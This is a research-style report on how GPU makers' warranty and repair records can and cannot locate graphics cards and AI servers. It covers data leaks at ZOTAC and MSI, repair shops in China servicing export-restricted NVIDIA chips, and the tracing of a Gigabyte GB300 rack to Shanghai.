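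ASUS staff in the United States and Canada also photograph or film parcels when they open them and when they send them out, according to the company's *Service Improvement Timeline*. Since June 2026 ASUS has been adding a way for owners to upload photos of a product before mailing it in. The pictures are meant to settle disputes about damage, but a photo an owner takes beside the computer might also show what else is in the room.

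In the same update, ASUS invited owners of faulty motherboards to upload a device list from DxDiag, a Windows diagnostic program. The list includes the graphics card's model but not its serial number, so ASUS can learn from a motherboard claim which model of GPU is in the machine, even if another company made the card.

None of these companies publishes the layout of its repair database. The table below combines the information they ask for with what staff would need to record to complete a claim.

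| Field | Where it comes from | What it can show about place |
|---|---|---|
| Serial and part numbers | Claim form, then the label | First destination, through the shipment list |
| Receipt | Sender's upload | Seller's location, often the buyer's address |
| Name, email address, telephone number | Claim form | Country, from the telephone code |
| Shipping address | Claim form | Where the sender wants the replacement |
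| National identity or tax number | Claim form, in some countries | Country that issued it |
| Fault description | Claim form | Nothing directly, but sometimes how the owner used the card |
| Tracking data | Parcel carrier | Where the parcel was posted |
| Inspection notes and photos | Repair centre | Signs of heavy use or of a rack |
| Replacement's serial number | Repair centre | Which card went to the shipping address |

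A refused claim can leave most of these fields on file too. Khan, in *ZOTAC Denies RMA For RTX 5070 Ti*, relays a Reddit post by an owner who paid $40 to send in a card with a fan problem. ZOTAC refused the claim because of scratches near the connector and offered to dispose of the card, which the owner said was fully functional. If an owner accepts such an offer, the shipment list still counts the discarded card.

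The cost of shipping a card also deters some claims. ASUS's *Important Information* lists one-way shipping labels for components in the United States and Canada from $25. ASUS also accepts out-of-warranty products if the owner pays a diagnostic fee in advance, so its repair files can include cards too old for a free repair, though owners of cheap old cards will seldom think the fee worth paying.

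### What leaked from ZOTAC and MSI

In July 2024, RMA documents from ZOTAC's American branch turned up in Google searches. A viewer of Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel about PC hardware, searched for his own name and found a document from his warranty claim. According to heise online's *Zotac breakdown*, the claim was a year old, and files uploaded through ZOTAC's RMA form had apparently gone into a public web directory that search engines could index.

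Most of the customer documents were invoices submitted as proof of purchase, which showed names, home addresses, email addresses and sometimes telephone numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Zotac server misconfig exposed customer info to Google searches* (2024) also mentions emails and spreadsheets, and at least one document with either an employer's tax number or a Social Security number. CyberInsider lists credit memos and chat logs.

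The contact details are well confirmed because two outlets did their own checks. heise online found documents still accessible through search engine caches, and Tom's Hardware found several customers' mailing addresses in search results after the links had stopped working.

It is less certain that the files contained serial numbers. Digital Trends wrote that the files had more than 20,000 entries, including serial numbers and detailed repair records that could be used to track individual products. Neither heise online nor Tom's Hardware mentions serial numbers. An invoice without a serial number shows that somebody at an address bought a certain model, but it can't be matched to a specific card on a shipment list.

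The directory also contained ZOTAC's invoices to American retailers and computer builders, some from as early as 2021. The invoices listed graphics cards in detail, with prices and payment terms. Someone with both sets of documents could have seen which companies bought a model from ZOTAC and where some of the final buyers lived.

MSI exposed repair records in the same month. *MSI Data Breach* (2025) on Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their details have leaked, lists 250,000 unique email addresses, along with names, phone numbers, physical addresses and warranty claims. MSI said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed the data. MSI also sells laptops, motherboards and monitors, so it is unknown how many of the people listed own graphics cards.

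### When the shop is the sender

ZOTAC's American customers dealt with the company directly, but many owners elsewhere return cards to the shop. Guru3D reported that owners of Palit and Gainward cards had to return them to the seller rather than the maker. PNY's *Graphics Cards Products* (2018), its warranty text for Asia, requires owners to go through the seller or an authorised distributor in their country. GALAX also refers owners to the local reseller or distributor, and Club 3D's *Limited Warranty & Returns* refers owners who bought from a reseller back to that reseller.

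The Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus, for example, says in *Details on the warranty score and return rate* that it handles communication and the movement of goods with manufacturers for customers who claim within the two-year statutory warranty. Service centres chosen by the manufacturers generally deal with the claims, but Digitec Galaxus can often arrange a replacement after a quick check. The retailer then has the customer's address, but the manufacturer may not.

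Whether the maker learns the user's address depends partly on what it asks for on the receipt. Sparkle, a board partner, accepts only invoices with the names and addresses of both seller and customer, so a shop that forwards the invoice also forwards the user's address. Club 3D asks for the date, product description and price, which a till receipt can show without naming the buyer.

Cards sold inside ready-made computers add another intermediary, the system builder that assembles and sells the computer. AMD says that only the builder supports or warrants products custom-built for it. If the builder replaces a card from its own stock, AMD may never learn which customer had it.

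Companies that buy in bulk often have separate warranty or repair arrangements. XFX limits its consumer warranty to household use in desktop computers and covers commercial users under another agreement. EVGA told trade customers to ask their sales representative about warranty terms, and MSI's *Gaming Gear Support* lists a separate RMA form for business partners. A search of consumer claims alone could therefore miss buyers with hundreds of cards.

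Intel's system shows what a company account can contain. According to Intel's *How To Submit an Online Warranty Request*, employees can file a claim online only if their company is in Intel's partner programme and they have the right permission. The form offers addresses already on file, and users can't edit the main one. A company returning several products attaches a spreadsheet with their serial numbers.

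Such a spreadsheet could come from one company that holds a large group of GPUs, or from a distributor that collects faulty cards from fifty shops. The maker can't tell which from forty claims sent from one address unless it knows what kind of business the sender runs. But a computing company that also sells a few PCs could reasonably describe itself as a reseller.

### EVGA's end to guest returns

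EVGA's American website once let customers request a repair without registering the product, through an option called Guest RMA. Lilly reported in *EVGA removes 'Guest RMA' option, but still warrants second-hand purchases* that the company had quietly removed it. Some customers suspected that EVGA wanted to avoid servicing cards worn out by cryptocurrency miners. EVGA told PC Gamer that second-hand owners could still register their cards and make warranty claims.

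After the change, every direct claim on EVGA's American site was linked to an account and a registered product. EVGA therefore learned the name of whoever had the card when it failed, including second-hand buyers, whom NVIDIA and ZOTAC exclude from their warranties. When a claim goes through a shop, the maker gets a trade address instead.

It also meant that some owners would register only because their card had broken, so failed cards would be overrepresented in EVGA's registration file. Anyone estimating registration rates from that file would need to separate registrations made shortly after purchase from those made on the day of a claim.

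### A different card comes back

EVGA's standard RMA gives the owner a replacement card, which has its own serial number. ZOTAC may repair the card or replace it with the same model, or with one of equal or greater performance if that model is unavailable. NVIDIA repairs Founders Edition cards where possible and may otherwise send a refurbished one.

Suppose the owner in the invented example, who posted her card from Potsdam, receives a refurbished card that the partner had repaired for somebody in Lyon. The partner repairs her old card and, three months later, sends it to a claimant in Madrid. The shipment list still shows that the distributor in Warsaw received that card. An investigator who finds it in Madrid and checks only the shipment list might think that a Polish trader had diverted it to Spain, when the partner had sent it there.

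ZOTAC and NVIDIA cover a replacement card only until the original warranty would have expired, so their staff need to connect the replacement with the original purchase. They probably store the old and new serial numbers together. If a shop gives the customer a new card from its own stock, however, the connection may exist only in the shop's records.

Some repaired cards go on sale again. ZOTAC sells refurbished graphics cards with a 90-day warranty through its own online store and its American eBay shop. MSI's *Refurbished Return Policy*, for its American store, allows up to 180 days. The maker learns the new buyer's delivery address from the sale, which is more than it knows about most cards sold through shops. The buyer then has only a few months to make a warranty claim.

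ASUS's North American repair centre began replacing individual components on graphics cards in 2024, and in August that year the company said owners there would get the same card back unless it was beyond repair. But in a separate notice for people sending in products, ASUS still promises a "certified and tested replacement unit" for graphics cards. Because the two statements conflict, an investigator can't assume that a card returned by ASUS has the same serial number as the one the owner sent in.

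A refund leaves the vendor with no replacement card to trace. Intel sometimes offers partner companies a refund when a replacement would take too long. Its file then contains the address of a former user, who may have bought another maker's card with the money.

### Servers and professional cards

Server manufacturers commonly sell support contracts tied to a server's serial number and site address. When a component fails, the manufacturer sends a spare to that address, sometimes with a technician to fit it, and takes the faulty part back.

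An on-site repair gives better location evidence than a consumer claim, because the technician has to go to the server, whereas a gamer can post a card from anywhere. A customer who wants to hide the site can have spares sent to an office and fit them without help, or do without the service contract. The address may also belong to a data centre that rents space to many companies, and then the manufacturer needs the contract to know whose server it is.

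Repairs can also change several identifiers at once. Some AI servers have eight GPUs on one baseboard. If the manufacturer replaces the whole assembly, all eight GPU serial numbers change, but the server's own number stays the same.

Advance replacement makes the timing more useful. Intel offers it to selected partner companies, which must return the faulty product within 30 days of receiving the new one. Intel stops offering it to companies that haven't returned the product after 60 days. If the customer has the new part delivered to where it is needed, the delivery record for that location is therefore at most weeks older than the physical check of the old unit.

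Manufacturers sometimes replace a part without seeing the old one. Intel lets some customers destroy faulty solid-state drives themselves when privacy rules prevent them from returning the data. This applies only to drives, but it shows that a manufacturer can have a replacement record without having read the old part's label.

Professional graphics cards for desktop workstations fall under NVIDIA's usual rule that owners contact the distributor or reseller first.

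### How many cards come back

Most board partners do not publish return rates, so the best recent figures come from companies that sell their cards. In January 2026, Puget Systems, an American workstation builder, reported 2025 failure rates of 0.25% for GeForce Founders Edition cards, 0.40% for ASUS cards and 0.45% for PNY cards. These figures probably understate the average failure rate, because Puget Systems named these as its most reliable consumer brands and it avoids products that perform badly.

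In another way, these rates overstate how often an owner would see a card fail, because Puget counts cards that fail its own tests before a computer ships. Puget caught more than three-quarters of motherboard failures in the factory. If the same were true of graphics cards, at most about 0.06% to 0.11% would have failed in customers' hands. The sample is also small for some brands. Puget does not say how many cards it sold, but ASUS made up a small part of its sales, and a single failure among 250 cards would give a rate of 0.40%.

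Digitec Galaxus counts warranty claims over 24 months and includes only brands with more than 300 sales. PC Guide's *Warranty & return rate stats reveal which GPU brands are the most reliable* gives the 2026 results as 0.1% for Founders Edition cards and 1.9% for Acer. The 0.1% figure could reflect a single claim if the shop sold between about 670 and 2,000 Founders Edition cards.

Halving these figures may understate the yearly rates. Digitec Galaxus uses only data from the last 24 months, so a card sold last month has had only a month to fail. If sales were steady, the average card in the sample had been in use for about a year, and Acer's yearly rate would be close to 1.9%, not the 0.95% that halving gives.

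| Estimate | Cards with a claim each year | Claims per 1,000 cards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% | 1 | Founders Edition cards at Digitec Galaxus |
| Middle | 0.5% | 5 | Slightly above Puget's three best brands |
| High | 2% | 20 | Acer cards at Digitec Galaxus |

The middle estimate is a judgement, since neither company publishes an average for all graphics cards. All three rates are for cards used mostly in ordinary computers, and there seems to be no equivalent figure for consumer cards running around the clock in racks. Those cards may well fail more often because their fans never stop, but their owners may claim less often because Gigabyte and NVIDIA void the warranty for that kind of use.

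These rates also include claims made to the seller, so they overstate how many users' addresses the maker receives. The middle estimate is five claims per 1,000 cards. If shops handled three of those without passing on the customer's details, the maker would learn two users' addresses a year per 1,000 cards. Faults that owners take to an independent repairer never reach the maker.

Warranty claims also differ from ordinary returns, which are much more common. PC Guide reports that customers sent back 11.3% of Acer's cards. Digitec Galaxus's return rate covers the last 12 months and includes cards that customers didn't want. In the two weeks after Christmas Eve 2025, Galaxus customers returned more graphics cards than any other product type except smartwatches. The shop tries to resell returned products, so a card can reach a second household without either household contacting the maker.

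A figure is missing for the share of data-centre GPU boards that go back to the maker each year. Studies of large clusters usually count the errors that interrupt a computation, and a restart clears some of those without a part being replaced. Puget excludes servers from its figures and gives only failure counts for professional workstation cards. In 2025 it recorded four failures among NVIDIA's RTX Ada cards and one among the newer RTX PRO Blackwell cards, excluding the high-wattage RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition. It called that model a "glaring exception" to the low failure rates but gave no number for it.

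## China's independent repair trade and the cards vendors never see

NVIDIA refuses to service data-centre GPUs running in countries where US export rules bar them, mainly China. In July 2025, after the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of NVIDIA's AI chips had entered China illegally, a company spokesperson called building data centres from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically". The statement appears in Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025), a repost of a CNBC story. According to RCR Wireless News, NVIDIA gave Bloomberg a similar answer about plans to install some 115,000 restricted chips in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai.

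In *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Maruccia quotes NVIDIA spokesman John Rizzo as saying that data centres are too complex for smuggling to be practical and that "we do not provide any support or repairs for restricted products". Maruccia also reports Rizzo's claim that NVIDIA's export control system tracks all GPU transactions, including second-hand sales of older accelerators. It is hard to see how NVIDIA could track a sale between two traders in Shenzhen unless one of them reported it.

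NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. In other countries, NVIDIA usually replaces GPUs that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years.

### Repair shops in Shenzhen

Reuters reporters spoke to two firms in Shenzhen that repair banned NVIDIA chips, mostly H100s but also A100s and other models. The firms said about a dozen companies offered such repairs.

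One firm had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it began working on AI chips in late 2024. Demand was high enough that its owners set up a separate company for AI chip orders. That company repairs up to 500 chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. Its advertising shows a room for 256 servers, where staff recreate a customer's data centre to test repairs. The other firm moved from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It can repair up to 200 chips a month and charges about 10% of a GPU's original price.

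The work includes fixing fans, finding and repairing faults in memory and circuit boards, replacing broken parts and testing software. Some of the chips had run day and night for years. Industry sources told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

Both firms spoke anonymously, and "up to 500" sounds more like a capacity than a count. Reuters doesn't report how often repairs succeed or how long they last. Still, the report undermines NVIDIA's claim that restricted products are unusable without official support, at least for individual GPUs. It doesn't show that a cluster of thousands could run well on such repairs, since a large computation can stall while a faulty part is out for repair.

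No later count of repairs seems to be public, but prices in 2026 suggest that repairs have become better value. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight GPUs, each accounts for about $10,000 at most, and a repair at the 2025 rates would cost 14% to 27% of that, down from 41% to 82% before prices tripled.

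Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) puts the price of a B300 server in Shenzhen at up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*, a Bulgarian account of Washington Post reporting, adds that the newspaper's journalists could not confirm that the B300 servers were in stock, though they did see GeForce RTX 5090 cards.

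### Estimating the number of chips from repairs

Repair volumes might roughly indicate how many restricted chips are in China. In 2025, US officials put the number at about 25,000, according to RCR Wireless News. If each chip needed a repair every two to five years, workshops would receive between about 420 and 1,040 a month. The two Shenzhen firms together claimed they could repair 700 a month, so they could have handled much of that work without the other ten.

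TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* applies the larger firm's figure to all twelve companies. That would mean 72,000 repairs a year, which would require 144,000 to 360,000 chips at the same failure rate. Either most of the firms are much smaller than the largest, or the officials' estimate was far too low.

Some of the repaired chips had also entered China legally. The A100 had been on sale for more than two years before the United States banned its export to China in September 2022, and the officials' figure may leave out chips that arrived before the ban. This weakens a high number of repairs as evidence of smuggling.

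### What an empty repair file means

The owner of a smuggled GPU gains nothing from a warranty claim, which would give NVIDIA a serial number and a Chinese address. NVIDIA's repair records are therefore least likely to include the owners whom export control officials most want to find.

If NVIDIA has no repair claims from a Chinese province, that should not change an official's estimate of whether the province has 10,000 smuggled H100s or none. Owners of smuggled H100s would make almost no claims, so an absence of claims is about as likely with 10,000 chips as with none. The same absence would be informative for 10,000 ordinary gaming cards, because at five claims per 1,000 cards a year, the official should expect about fifty claims a year.

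Some legal owners are also missing from vendors' repair records. A Chinese university that bought A100 servers in 2021 broke no American rule, but Reuters describes the repair ban as covering restricted products in China and mentions no exception for earlier purchases. NVIDIA may still have a record of the original sale, but it will have no repair claims to update the servers' location.

Licensing makes the repair evidence harder to interpret. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026), an AFP story from November, reports that Washington bars exports of Blackwell and Rubin chips to China but has eased controls on the older H200, though its conditions make approval difficult. An H200 in China may therefore be licensed or smuggled, and presumably only a licensed one qualifies for service.

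Large clusters of permitted GPUs are more likely to appear in the records. In December 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* reported that companies including ByteDance had tested large clusters of the RTX Pro 5500, a professional desktop GPU that complies with US export rules. Buyers of this chip have no export-related reason to avoid Nvidia. However, Chinese companies have asked server manufacturers to boost its performance, and such changes might affect the warranty.

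Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. AFP gives the example of a GPU in Johor, Malaysia, that a customer in Shenzhen uses over the internet. If it fails, the data centre can ask for an official repair, and the vendor will have the right location but no indication of who was using it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to data centres anywhere that provide large-scale computing to Chinese companies. The rule may give some of these data centres a new reason to keep their customers' names out of repair correspondence.

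### Dies that leave their boards

The maker's records for consumer cards can be wrong even when someone returns a card. Workshops in China take the GPU die and memory off gaming cards and mount them on new boards that fit into AI servers. The original board, with its serial number, goes elsewhere.

Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a video of workers rebuilding RTX 5090 cards for AI servers, made by Ajian Talk, who posts on the Chinese video site Bilibili. The video shows a Shenzhen company called CT with stacks of boxed RTX 5090s from Zotac, Palit and Inno3D, although US rules allow only a "D" version of the card in China. Workers first test the cards, reject defective ones and remove the coolers from the rest. They use heat to remove the die and memory from the board, clean them, replace the tiny solder balls underneath and solder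 them to a thinner board. A new cooler blows hot air out of the back, so that up to eight cards fit in one server. The company then tests each finished card for 24 hours.

When a workshop moves a GPU die to a new board, the serial number stays with the old board, or with the backplate or cooler if the workshop sells those separately. This is because NVIDIA labels its own GPUs on the rear plate near the mounting bracket, and partners also label the finished card. Any number the workshop puts on the new board will be missing from the original partner's shipment list.

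In a hypothetical case, a partner ships an RTX 5090 to a distributor in Hamburg. A trader takes it to Shenzhen, where a workshop moves the die to a new board for a server in Guiyang. Someone else reassembles the old board and cooler and sells them as a complete card to a man in Lyon, who sends it to the partner for repair when his screen stays blank. The partner's records show the card first in Hamburg and then in Lyon, but the die is running in Guiyang.

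The board might not leave the country of sale. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation based on interviews in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United States, describes an American buyer who strips graphics cards and ships the GPUs to Chinese companies. An empty board later found in the United States would still have a genuine label that the board partner could trace to an American distributor.

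Software might help if it could read an identifier tied to the die. NVIDIA's UUID is the obvious candidate, but the company does not explain whether it stays the same after the die moves to a new board.

When the partner's staff open an empty board, they will see that the die is missing and know that the shipment list no longer shows where that GPU is. If several empty boards come from one lot, the partner could trace them through the distributor to the people who supplied the workshop, though probably not to the servers.

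### Where empty cards come from

Buyers have reported several empty cards, but it's hard to establish how each one lost its die. *User Receives MSI RTX 5090 With GPU And VRAM Chips Torn Off* (Khan, 2025) relayed a Reddit user's account of buying a new MSI card from Amazon's French site and finding the die and memory gone. Khan suggested that a Chinese workshop had removed them. A correction of 11 August 2025 cast doubt on the account, citing the suspiciously low price, inconsistent photographs, and the possibility that the card was used or came from another seller.

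The American repair shop Northridge Fix opened an ASUS RTX 4090 that a customer had bought on eBay and found that the GPU die and memory were missing. Tom's Hardware reports in *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* that the shop receives such cards all the time, and attributes most of them to conversion workshops in China. The customer had sent the card to an independent repairer, so ASUS may never have learned that the parts were missing.

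Return fraud is another explanation. Club386's *eBay seller finds missing GPU and memory* reports that a seller sold a working Zotac RTX 5090 on eBay and got it back without its die and its 16 memory chips. The buyer appears to have kept the parts and claimed a refund. The parts may also have ended up on a new board, but nothing in the report connects the buyer to China.

There is good evidence that Chinese workshops move dies to new boards and that empty cards reach buyers in other countries. Nobody appears to have matched an empty board to a particular rebuilt card, so any claim that an empty card came from an AI server workshop is conjecture. Ordinary repairers also move dies. In Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic*, a technician uses parts from a donor board to turn a gaming card into a faster model. A mismatch between a card's label and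 its die therefore doesn't show that anyone was trying to hide something.

### Traces outside the vendors' records

Part of the independent repair supply chain is easy to see. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB* describes a kit for rebuilding the card with 48 GB of memory. TechPowerUp reports that RTX 4090 conversions flooded Chinese resale markets with cheap coolers and bare boards. Someone who counted the listings for these parts could estimate how many cards the workshops were converting, without help from a board partner.

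The rebuilt cards can also provide clues. A Russian YouTuber took apart a 48 GB RTX 4090 and linked it to Peladin, a Chinese manufacturer, by the design of its cooler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*. This is one reviewer's identification, but an investigator with several seized cards could compare them and perhaps find the workshop's customers through its invoices.

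The buyer GamersNexus interviewed sent GPUs from the United States to China without their boards. A customs entry for such a parcel could reveal the shipper and consignee even though the cards' serial numbers stayed behind. But smugglers may falsify shipping documents, as prosecutors allege the defendants did in the American case Maruccia describes.

Donor boards and test software are less useful as leads. Tom's Hardware reports in *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery* that donor boards for the RTX 5090 are hard to find, so a shop buying many might stand out. But a workshop that uses newly made boards doesn't need them. Reuters doesn't name the software that the Shenzhen firms use for testing. If it is NVIDIA's ordinary driver, NVIDIA would struggle to tell a workshop's download from a gamer's.

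Purchasing documents are much better at locating restricted server chips. In November 2026, The Standard's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* carried a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures, which described projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around restricted NVIDIA processors. Mint's *Nvidia processors power Chinese AI data centre projects worth $3 billion* gives examples from the same review, including a computing centre in Gansu province intended for about 3,072 processors and a purchase of three H100s by Shenzhen University.

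Many of these documents describe plans, and the Gansu papers do not establish that the chips arrived. Wuxi's city government, however, announced in March 2025 that a cluster of H800s was operating. Buyers who keep purchases out of public tenders would also be missing from this evidence.

The repair shops probably have the best records of GPUs that NVIDIA will not service. A shop needs to know who sent a chip and where to return it, and it may well note the serial number. Repairing banned chips is legal in China, but Reuters' sources would not be named because they did not want attention from the Chinese or American government. American officials would have little chance of seeing the shops' customer lists.

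## How a warranty database identified a server rack in Shanghai

Chinese lenders file descriptions of the equipment they lend against, and in November 2026 Bloomberg News found a serial number in one of these filings. It belonged to a GB300 NVL72, a data-centre rack that holds 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, is about the size of a very large refrigerator and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. According to the filing, the rack was in Shanghai. It has always been illegal to ship Blackwell chips to China without an American licence.

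### From a loan to a model name

*Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg story of 27 November carried in The Straits Times, is about a data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The site has ties to Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. She used to control Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials are investigating over suspected chip smuggling.

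Shanghai Shuoyao, a company active at the site, offered the rack as collateral to Shanghai Innovation Bank, which lent 96 million yuan ($14 million, according to NDTV Profit's version of the story). The bank's paperwork, submitted to Chinese regulators in November, included the rack's serial number.

Bloomberg's reporters entered the number in a public warranty database. The result listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and gave a model name that matched Gigabyte's GB300 NVL72 rack. Gigabyte builds servers for companies as well as graphics cards, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*.

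Bloomberg did not name the database. If it was Gigabyte's own, the reporters must have guessed the maker or tried several makers' pages in turn, which would have taken little effort. Bloomberg also did not publish the serial number, so readers can't repeat the search.

The reporters then gave Gigabyte the number and asked when it had sold the rack and to whom. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy. Bloomberg could therefore publish what the rack was, who had pledged it and where it was supposed to be, but not how it had left Gigabyte.

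### What Gigabyte found in its own records

Two days later, on the evening of 29 November, Gigabyte announced that the serial number belonged to a sample unit it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, after obtaining an export licence. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported the statement in *彭博追查GB300流入中國大陸 技嘉：相關流程完整且合法合規*. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, spokesman Vincent Liu repeated the account at a press conference the next morning and said the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai. Gigabyte's shares fell nearly 6% that morning.

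Gigabyte evidently could match the serial number to a shipment, and did so quickly once its share price and reputation were at risk. But it withheld the customer's name.

| Question | Answer | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the rack? | Yangtze River Delta Project, Shanghai | Loan filing |
| Who pledged it? | Shanghai Shuoyao | Loan filing |
| Who made it? | Gigabyte | Public warranty database |
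| What model was it? | GB300 NVL72 | Public warranty database |
| When did it leave Gigabyte? | Late 2025 | Gigabyte's internal records |
| Which country did it go to first? | Malaysia | Gigabyte's internal records |
| Who was the first buyer? | Not public | Gigabyte knows but will not say |
| How did it get from Malaysia to Shanghai? | Unknown | Gigabyte says it does not know |

Liu's description of the buyer, reported in 聯合新聞網's *伺服器遭轉賣上海？*, could fit many companies. The Malaysian company had bought from Gigabyte before but still counted as a new customer, and it accounted for a single-digit percentage of Gigabyte's revenue. Gigabyte believed it had sent the company further small shipments after the sample.

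One guess is that the buyer was connected with Megaspeed. The US government had just blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries, because of the risk that they would divert chips. According to trade data, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported NVIDIA hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including Gigabyte's server business. Shanghai Shuoyao has confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed. But Gigabyte would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer, and Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An authority with the power to demand Gigabyte's sales records could check the guess against them.

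Gigabyte presumably had to name the customer when it applied for the export licence, so the authority that issued the licence may already know who bought the rack, though the public doesn't. Liu said on 30 November that neither American officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted the company.

### Was the rack really there?

Liu also questioned whether the rack was in Shanghai. He argued that a report of a serial number turning up there did not prove that the machine had, and that Gigabyte would have to hear from its customer whether someone had forged something or resold the rack. Gigabyte had a reason to be cautious, since confirmation would make the sale embarrassing, but his distinction is fair. The warranty database shows which product Gigabyte assigned a number to. Bloomberg relied on documents from the borrower and the bank for the rack's location.

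The serial number is very unlikely to have been invented, because it matches one that Gigabyte gave to a GB300 rack. Whoever supplied it probably had the rack, its paperwork or a photograph of its label. A borrower could therefore have copied the number and pledged a rack they didn't have.

The size of the loan is some evidence that the bank took the collateral seriously. If the rack was the only security, the bank lent about $194,000 for each of its 72 GPUs. Ferreira's Shenzhen price for a B300 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, was up to $3.4 million, or $425,000 per GPU if the server holds eight. The American price would be about $71,000 to $85,000 per GPU. The loan was thus more than twice the American value of the chips and less than half their black-market value. A bank would be unlikely to lend on those terms without knowing what the hardware could sell for in China, and that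 knowledge would give it good reason to have someone inspect the rack. There is no report that anyone did, and the loan may have had other security.

Finding the rack could settle the matter, but its serial number alone would not account for all the hardware inside. A rack of this kind contains many separate servers, some of which an owner can remove or replace, and the database presumably describes the rack as Gigabyte built it. To confirm that all 72 GPUs were in Shanghai, an inspector would also have to read each GPU's own identifier.

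黃 (2026) reports in *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清：合法出口馬來西亞* that Gigabyte has begun checking its internal systems against customs papers and has asked the customer for proof. Gigabyte's export documents should confirm the trip to Malaysia, but they are less likely to show what happened afterwards, because a later exporter would have filed separate papers, possibly with a false description of the goods.

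Bloomberg may have found an example of such a description. In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the data centre, received an $11 million shipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai. The customs document listed the goods as "storage chassis", the enclosures for storage servers, but the product code was for computing servers. The units were priced at $264,108 each, so there were about 42 of them. That price is too high for storage chassis and within the range for servers with chips from Hopper, the NVIDIA generation before Blackwell. The shipment can't have included the GB300 rack if Gigabyte is right that the rack left its possession in late 2025. The customs record contains a route, a date and a recipient, but apparently no serial number to link the units to anything in the loan filings.

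### The equipment without serial numbers

Most of the equipment in the Shanghai filings is harder to trace. Shanghai Kezhan described a GB200 server, another Blackwell product, when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a local government agency. It also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips, which are part of the Hopper generation. The servers' model names had a Gigabyte prefix, so the maker is fairly clear. But the documents listed no serial numbers, and Gigabyte must have sold the same models to many customers. Even with full access to Gigabyte's sales files, an investigator would still have to check candidate orders one by one.

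A third company, Shanghai Longjie, has the same parent as Shanghai Shuoyao. Shanghai Innovation Bank lent it 200 million yuan, also against restricted NVIDIA chips. Bloomberg had reported earlier in November that Longjie's filings listed Hopper-chip servers made by Super Micro and Dell, two large American manufacturers. Bloomberg repeated this in its later story but did not explain how its reporters identified the makers or say whether they had the servers' serial numbers. The US may have approved the shipments.

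An earlier Bloomberg investigation, possibly of the same servers, relied on Chinese government filings and a person familiar with the purchase. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) summarised it on 14 November. Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore-based NVIDIA partner, had bought Dell servers with H800 chips, and the filings later linked the servers to a Shanghai firm. Bloomberg's source could identify the buyer, which the warranty database could not do for the Gigabyte rack. But outsiders can check a serial number more easily than a person's account, and Bloomberg did not say how the Shanghai firm had acquired the equipment.

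In another case, reported by Tom's Hardware, the Chinese data-centre supplier Sharetronic offered AI servers as collateral for some of its bank loan applications and gave a credit agency redacted invoices. Most described the servers in general terms, but two, from May and June 2025, listed specific Super Micro and Dell models. Sharetronic said it had acquired its assets legally. An invoice that names a model can show that the equipment was restricted, as the database did for the Gigabyte rack. But without a serial number, it doesn't identify the individual unit, whose first buyer an investigator would want to find.

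Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) reports that companies linked to Alice Huang had listed up to 764 servers and computing modules, worth $270 million, and $31 million of networking equipment in a credit registry run by China's central bank. The records did not show whether the servers contained chips barred from export to China, or when and how the equipment entered the country.

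China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) attributes up to 512 of the servers to Century Litong, a server-rental company, under five leasing agreements between May and December 2024. Four of the agreements placed the equipment at an AI supercomputing centre in Shanghai. The other 252 items were computing modules that a related company, Wuhu Century Longteng, pledged to Ping An Bank in April 2026 for a $70 million loan. The registry documents gave no location for these modules, which made up a third of the items.

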